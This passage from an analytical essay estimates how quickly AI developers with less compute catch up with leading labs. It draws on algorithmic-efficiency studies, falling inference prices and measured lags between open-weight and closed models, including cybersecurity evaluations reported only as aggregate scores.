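Beren (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data, aimed at the skills people care about. Llama 2, from 2023, probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this view, a follower saves compute partly by not learning things the older model learned. It also spends money on data. Beren puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, at around $1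 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. A count of the follower's training operations leaves out that spending, as well as the compute behind any stronger model whose outputs the follower trained on.

The most important objection for commercial leads is that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. Of the two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B took an eleventh of the training compute but generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model. At Scher's preferred prices, running the tests cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous uses, because each task still costs little. He cites an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The commenter replied that running costs do matter for the tasks businesses pay for today. Both can be right,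 because a company may need millions of successes where a criminal needs only a handful.

### A forecast for September 2026

After a long argument about method, Scher and the commenter made similar forecasts. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each forecast the least compute that would be needed a year later to train a model that scores 65. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³ operations, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter forecast 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

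The index then changed, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did in 2025. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50. On 4 September 2026, weeks before the deadline, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again, adding harder tasks and dropping a set of science questions that the best models had mastered. By November the index had reached version 5.0, according to Raschka (2026).

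Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026) lists V3.2-Exp at 32.9 on the index in April 2026, so the old target of 65 corresponds to about 33 on that scale. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had scored 32 in March 2026. It had therefore almost matched V3.2-Exp in about five months.

No training-compute figure is available for Qwen3.5 9B, so it can only be estimated roughly. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Qwen3.5 9B, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what V3.2-Exp took. If it used twice as many, the fraction is about half. At these rates, the compute needed for a given score would fall about 24-fold or 5-fold in a year.

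Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model scored 42 with reasoning in April (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and a successor of the same size scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026). The 4-billion-parameter model had scored 27 in March. If it improved by a similar amount, it passed the target before the deadline. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would have taken perhaps 4 × 10²³ operations, which would make the commenter's forecast nearly right. This is a guess, because both the improvement and the number of tokens are assumed.

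There is also some evidence that the small models' scores overstated their ability. In April, DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 9B* puts V4 Pro at 31 and Qwen3.5 9B at 14. V4 Pro's score fell by 40% and Qwen3.5 9B's by 56%. Newer versions of the index rely more on private tests, which developers can't tune for, and on longer, more realistic tasks, which are harder for small models. Either change could explain why the smaller model's score fell more.

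### Retraining old models

Statistical estimates compare models that different people built for different purposes. Researchers can get cleaner evidence from an experiment in which they train an old design and a new one to the same target and compare the compute each needed.

The best-known example is AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Ho and colleagues recount that by 2019 Hernandez and Brown could match it with 44 times less compute, a 1.7-fold fall each year. A statistical estimate for image classification, made with a method similar to the one used for language models, puts the fall at 2.5-fold each year. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 design matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, a nearly fourfold fall each year, but the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, was invented during that period.

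In another experiment, the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept its original size but used modern training techniques, and its error rate fell by 60%. That is a modest gain from three decades of research, and it suggests that very small models benefit much less from new methods than large ones do.

Experiments on small language models support the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, in which three widely used improvements together cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the improvements they tested on small models, including the switch to Transformers, together cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, which is too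 high because the improvements partly overlap. Multiplying the savings claimed in individual papers will overestimate progress for the same reason.

The comparison for larger models is looser. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. The two models differ in their data as well as their design, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Epoch AI derives a yearly efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold from results like this.

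### Gains that appear only at large scale

A new method can help only slightly in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. This happens when its loss falls more steeply than the old method's as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, removing four later improvements from the Transformer made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tested.

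They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 352. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text, which developers adopted after 2022, reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and this gain too grows with scale. The other changes combined contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors explain about 3,360 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

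Developers of any size get the 2.6-fold part of the gain, which comes to 9% a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain from algorithms could be as little as 20-fold for someone training with 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain that cheaper chips would provide in a decade. If so, a small follower would depend mainly on hardware.

The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure comes from extending a curve across five orders of magnitude. Researchers also have years of experience training large Transformers and almost none training large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the difference. The experiments also didn't vary the training data. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. He points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute,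 which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. Alibaba's small models also fit that explanation.

Despite these doubts, the measured rate of progress clearly depends on the starting point. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but only a single factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If the leader already uses this method, a follower that adopts it only removes its own handicap. Rates measured against old designs can therefore overstate how quickly anyone will catch today's leaders.

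*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability in proportion, but only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed at T, capability stops rising at T². A follower stuck with a tenth of the leader's compute would stall at a hundredth of the leader's maximum capability, however good the published methods became. The real effect is surely milder, but where gains need scale, the access effect reaches large companies long before it reaches small ones.

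A follower needs enough compute to benefit from methods that only work at scale. Josephson credits such methods with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and notes that DeepSeek used several of them. DeepSeek had far less compute than Meta, but enough for these methods to work. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

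### Estimates from 2026

In his February essay for Epoch AI, Ho raised his estimate of the fall to about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledged that the exact numbers are rough. He trusts their general size because several methods agree that the fall is at least severalfold, although those methods share many of the same weaknesses.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a much lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running open models and a sixth each to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, the image-classification estimate and the 9% annual gain that doesn't depend on scale. He wanted to know how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run as researchers, so he had reasons to leave out much of what helps a follower,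 and his figure is best read as a low estimate of the rate of catch-up.

The table applies the catch-up formula to each estimate, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and fivefold yearly growth.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 11 (8 to 13) |
| MIRI, models from 2023 to 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 6 (4 to 12) |
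| Epoch AI, Ho's estimate of February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 7 (5 to 12) |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 11 (8 to 14) |

One result fits none of these rates. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this limit to earlier generations and tested it on later ones, and it held to within 2% on four of six benchmarks. Taken literally, this means that the same compute gave about the same best score for years on those tests, so g was close to 1. The limit kept rising steadily only in mathematical reasoning.

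The most likely explanation is that the compute needed for a given score has fallen at very different rates for different skills. It fell quickly in mathematics and reasoning, where developers put in enormous effort. On other tests, later models mostly reached scores that the best earlier models of the same size had already reached. If so, a follower with little compute can expect to catch up soonest on the skills that the whole industry is working to improve, and much more slowly on the rest.

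## How fast the price of running a model at a given level has fallen

Companies publish what they charge to run their models, usually in dollars per million tokens, so researchers can track these prices more closely than training compute.

A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because reasoning models use far more tokens than older ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the cost of running a model through a whole benchmark.

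### The cost of a given score

They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for that model at the time. They took past prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website from April 2024 to November 2025. A model whose price changed counts once for each price.

The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The sample for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 109 prices. The sample for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, has only 21 prices for 19 models.

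Newer models are usually both better and differently priced, so a simple average of prices over time would mix the two changes. To separate them, the paper fits this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

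The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Prices used | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

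Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The result for software is weak because its interval includes a rise in costs. When they added back the poor-value models they had excluded, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper chips and thinner margins. Anyone with chips can offer such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided out the fall in hardware costs, which was about 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. The remaining fall, which they attribute to algorithms, was 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on AIME.

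Closed models got cheaper slightly faster than open ones, and the paper attributes the difference to competition. It doesn't list rates for closed models, but dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open ones gives a rough estimate of competition's effect. On GPQA Diamond, the three factors are 1.43 for hardware, 3.2 for algorithms and 1.15 for competition, which multiply to 5.3. On AIME, they are 1.43, 3.3 and 2.5.

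The factor for competition is the least certain. The interval for open models on AIME runs from 1.9 to 11.3, so the apparent difference between open and closed models may be chance. "Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation as well as better designs. Distillation requires a stronger model, so some of this saving was possible only because somebody had already trained one.

The rate also depends on the score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For scores between 40% and 60%, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which suggests that sellers cut their margins. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs help strong models more than weak ones.

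### Why some estimates are far higher

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI reported much faster declines. They tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given level of performance. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, that price fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several levels on each, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They allow for the growing number of tokens that models use. Their data start in April 2024 and so exclude the first year after GPT-4's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also use almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

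The small number of models best explains the 900-fold figure, which matches the trend for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. That trend covers only four models, from May to December 2024. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet $6, Gemini 1.5 Pro $2.19 and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, $0.12. Without Phi 4, the same calculation gives a fall of about 30-fold a year. The period can't explain the figure, because those seven months fall within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Long chains of reasoning can't explain it either, because none of the four is a reasoning model.

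Counting tokens makes a bigger difference for newer models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year, even though the price per token must have nearly tripled. Epoch AI now says its 2025 figures on token prices aren't ideal evidence, partly because they don't account for reasoning models.

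Its newest estimate does account for them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. On average the cost fell 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

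Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while nobody else offers the same capability, and that competition and better technology soon remove that premium. This pattern may also help explain the 31-fold and 1.7-fold rates in *The Price of Progress*, because models generally reached the highest scores most recently.

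### Why other estimates are lower

These estimates all concentrate on the cheapest or best-value models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market, combining 21,024 posted prices with a measure of capability drawn from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by only about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Existing models hardly changed in price, and the fall came from new models that offered more capability for about the same money. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

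Much of the gap probably comes from including models that a careful buyer would avoid. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among the good-value models but only 1.2-fold among all of them. Zhu's main figure also leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but had too little data to establish a fall. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so they can't test the 13-fold estimate.

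Zhu also estimated the price fall without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but cut the estimated price fall roughly in half under two of the three statistical methods. If leaked questions do inflate newer models' scores, any study that holds capability constant by comparing prices at equal benchmark scores overstates how fast capability gets cheaper.

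Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models ($0.50 to $5). Du found no clear trend for flagship models (above $5). These figures don't measure how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper, because a model whose price falls far enough moves to a lower tier, which limits how far prices within a tier can fall. Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, well inside the flagship range. The fits are also weak, explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices. The data do show that companies have kept charging high prices for their newest models.

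### The best model gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, even as each level of performance got cheaper. These estimates depend on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Leading models have become larger and reason for longer, which has more than offset the savings on each operation. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

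Some of the improvement in benchmark scores came from spending more to run the models. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. A $0.10 model roughly matched the AIME score that a $1 model had achieved three months before. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved results on these two benchmarks without directly making models more expensive to run.

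The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. Suppose running this year's best model through a set of questions costs $100, and it gets half of them right. If the cost of any given score falls tenfold a year and the cost of running the newest best model rises threefold, then next year it will cost $10 to get half the questions right and $300 to run the newest best model on the same set.

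| | Cost of scoring 50% | Cost of scoring 70% | Cost of scoring 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $100 | no model can | no model can |
| Next year | $10 | $300 | no model can |
| The year after | $1 | $30 | $900 |

The price in every column falls, but the best model available costs nine times as much after two years. Matching last year's best score costs a thirtieth as much as running the newest model. This thirtyfold gap is the yearly rise in the best model's price multiplied by the yearly fall in the price of a given score. With the full ranges in *The Price of Progress*, last year's best score would cost between a 15th and a 180th as much as this year's.

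The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models largely by getting them to make good use of longer outputs. Users pay for the extra length every time they run the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI replies that this extra cost doesn't last, because the price of a given capability keeps falling. If the price fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch accepts that the fall may slow, because a very small model may never manage general agentic work and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Both are right, because customers who can wait will eventually avoid the extra cost, while those who always need the newest capability will keep paying it.

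### What prices reveal about a compute lead

A falling price doesn't show that a follower has caught up, because the leader may have cut it. Roodman and Bye estimate that an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but the release on that date was o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leaders less than they appear to, since the leaders' own models also get cheaper at every level.

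So it matters who sells the cheapest model at each level, and in 2024 OpenAI's rivals did. In data collected by Cottier and colleagues, OpenAI lowered the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond once, with GPT-4 Turbo. The next four models to lower it came from Mistral, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. By November 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models offered much of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium costs, while closed models mostly held the highest scores.

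Prices also include a margin, which can disappear much faster than technology improves. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek then offered R1, a model of similar ability, for $0.55. This 96% discount suggests that a good part of o1's price was margin. It doesn't prove, as Du claims, that o1's price reflected market power and not cost, because o1 may have been a larger model and DeepSeek may have sold R1 at little or no profit.

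A reader of Roodman and Bye's post asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors covering AI companies' losses. A constant subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them keep falling. For prices to fall 13-fold a year while costs fell only 6.5-fold, the share of costs that customers pay would have to halve every year, reaching an eighth of its starting level after three years. Subsidies could easily distort a single launch price, but they probably can't explain most of a fall that has lasted for years.

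Even a price with no margin or subsidy measures only the cost of running a model. Luna's customers pay a small fraction of a cent per question, but that doesn't indicate how much a rival would have to spend to build a similar model.

Prices are much better evidence of who can afford to use a capability widely. The business school IMD reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. If prices fell tenfold, the same use would cost $250,000 to $1 million a month, provided the engineers didn't switch to a newer, more expensive model. The saving on finished work is smaller, because companies also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. If running the model accounts for half the cost of a job, making the model free would only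 halve that cost.

Falling prices make catching up look easier than it is for a developer short of chips. A thinner profit margin lowers the price of an answer but not the number of operations it takes. In the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms reduces that number. If a follower has matched the leader's model but has a tenth as much compute for inference and gets no new chips, the arithmetic of the catch-up formula gives 2.1 years before it can produce as many answers at that level as the leader can today. A tenfold yearly fall in prices would suggest one year. A follower can therefore match a leader's score within months and still be unable to serve as many customers.

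The rising cost of the best models adds to this advantage. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to them may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. They also expect these costs to slow research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce enormous numbers of attempted solutions. A developer with little compute produces these attempts more slowly, so its experiments take longer even if it knows the leader's methods.

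## How far behind followers have been

The catch-up formula predicts a lag from assumptions about compute and efficiency. Researchers can also measure lags directly and see which assumptions would produce them.

### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time between its model's release and the earlier release of the first leading model to reach the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for major open-weight releases since May 2024. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale, and dates each open-weight release by the day the model's parameters, or weights, became public.

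| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five lags show no clear trend. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, has the longest, so a company's total compute alone doesn't determine how far behind its models are.

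A lag keeps growing until a follower releases a better model. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

This method can measure the lag only at capability levels that followers have already reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody yet knows how long open-weight developers will need to close that gap. If the leaders have just made an unusually large jump, the measured lag will not reflect it for months.

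### Estimates from other tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose parameters are private, by four months on average. In points, the difference was 8, about as much as separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months and about 7 points.

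Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar 4.4 months, based on a fit to the evaluation group METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models, which would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. However, Mozilla calls its analysis a simplified reproduction, so it provides only limited support for that projection.

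Followers have usually been further behind in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

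Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Someone with a gaming computer is therefore only several months further behind the frontier than the best-funded open-weight developers.

### Are Chinese models falling further behind?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI (2026) described eight months as the typical American lead and did not claim that the lag was growing. But several news stories that year reported that China was losing ground, and one of them, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, attributed that finding to CAISI.

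CAISI's next result suggests that the lag is shrinking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Results for two models don't establish a trend in either direction.

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Earlier estimates had put China six to 12 months behind. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. Across 41 tasks in attacking browser software, the strongest American models gained the ability to run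 arbitrary code in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

The most recent warnings are about future lags. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The day before, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy from. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between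 its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Slower releases lengthen the lag even if each model is just as close to the frontier when it comes out. Suppose a company's models are always two months behind at release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other companies' releases in the meantime would limit the increase in followers' overall lag, unless a rule that slowed the first company's releases delayed theirs too.

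Measured lags have not grown much so far. Epoch AI's average rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's figures for cybersecurity fell. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), AISI judged that the cybersecurity lag had broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the true gap may be widening, but these measurements would not show a gap that leaders keep private.

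### Why the figures differ

The choice of tasks affects the measured lag the most. No single number of months describes Kimi K3's results on three kinds of work. It ranked first in front-end coding and, according to Mozilla, nearly tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

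Followers tend to lag further behind on long tasks. On AISI's short exercises in individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a whole network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer long tests, but the result fits Fogelson and colleagues' argument that small differences in reliability matter more when a task has many steps.

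Tuning models to well-known benchmarks, already a problem in MIRI's data, makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an unusually clear example. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI selected in advance, some of which are not public, it lagged by eight months. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three public sets of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another.

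Tuning can't explain the whole difference, because the private tests also covered different skills. But the same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test. Followers have a strong reason to advertise a short lag, so private tests are the better guide.

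The measured lag also depends on how the tester runs the models. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the closed models it compared with GLM-5.2 to measure their full ability. Customers get versions that refuse more requests, so for some uses the practical lag is shorter than the measured one.

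These lags are counted from public release, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score privately well before then. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add 117 days to the lag of any model that later matched o3. Followers also hold models back, which offsets some of this, but a leader that uses its best model for its own research benefits from it long before releasing it.

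The follower's release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October and published its weights in November. Its lag is 64 days if measured to the November date, but between 30 and 60 days if measured to the October one. The October date is the right one for a rival that is losing customers, and the November date for a government worried about copies that nobody can withdraw.

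*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, in which developers relied first on larger training runs, then on reasoning, and then on models that act as agents. It measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era, and finds that this time halved with each era. In the paper's account, a leader pulls ahead with a new technique, rivals work out what it did, and the lag shrinks until the next jump. This helps explain why DeepSeek-R1's lag in Raschka's series is longer than Llama's. Llama 3.1 came late in its era, when the main techniques were widely known, while R1 was one of the first responses to OpenAI's reasoning models.

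Even with the same tasks and dates, a lag estimated from a single model is imprecise. Four months corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or 2 points a month. Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, scores 148, with a 95% interval from 145 to almost 155. That interval alone covers nearly five months of progress. An average over several models is more reliable, and a change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

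### How large the compute gap is

In the best available comparison between companies, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It adds that OpenAI's lead over those two was even larger. The gap between countries depends on whether one counts chips by where they are or by who uses them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold gap. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they have had more computing capacity than the chips in China alone provide.

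Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The gap in training compute could be smaller than the gap in spending if followers devoted a larger share of their compute to final training runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that devoted three times as large a share to its final run would use about 30% as much compute in that run as the leader. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, like their larger rivals, spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

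Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks the overall compute gap has probably stayed about the same, and that this is why followers haven't fallen far behind. That explanation fits the catch-up formula. Ho expects American companies' enormous new data centres to widen the gap in the next few years, but he is much less certain about the longer run.

### Running the catch-up formula backwards

If the lag and the compute gap k are known, the formula gives the product of g, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability level, and b, the yearly growth of the follower's compute:

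g × b = k^(12 / lag in months)

With a four-month lag and a tenfold gap, the exponent is 3, so growth in the follower's compute and the efficiency gains available to it must together amount to a factor of 1,000 a year. With the same lag and a threefold gap, the factor is only 27. The table repeats the calculation for other lags, with the follower's compute assumed to grow fivefold a year in order to isolate g.

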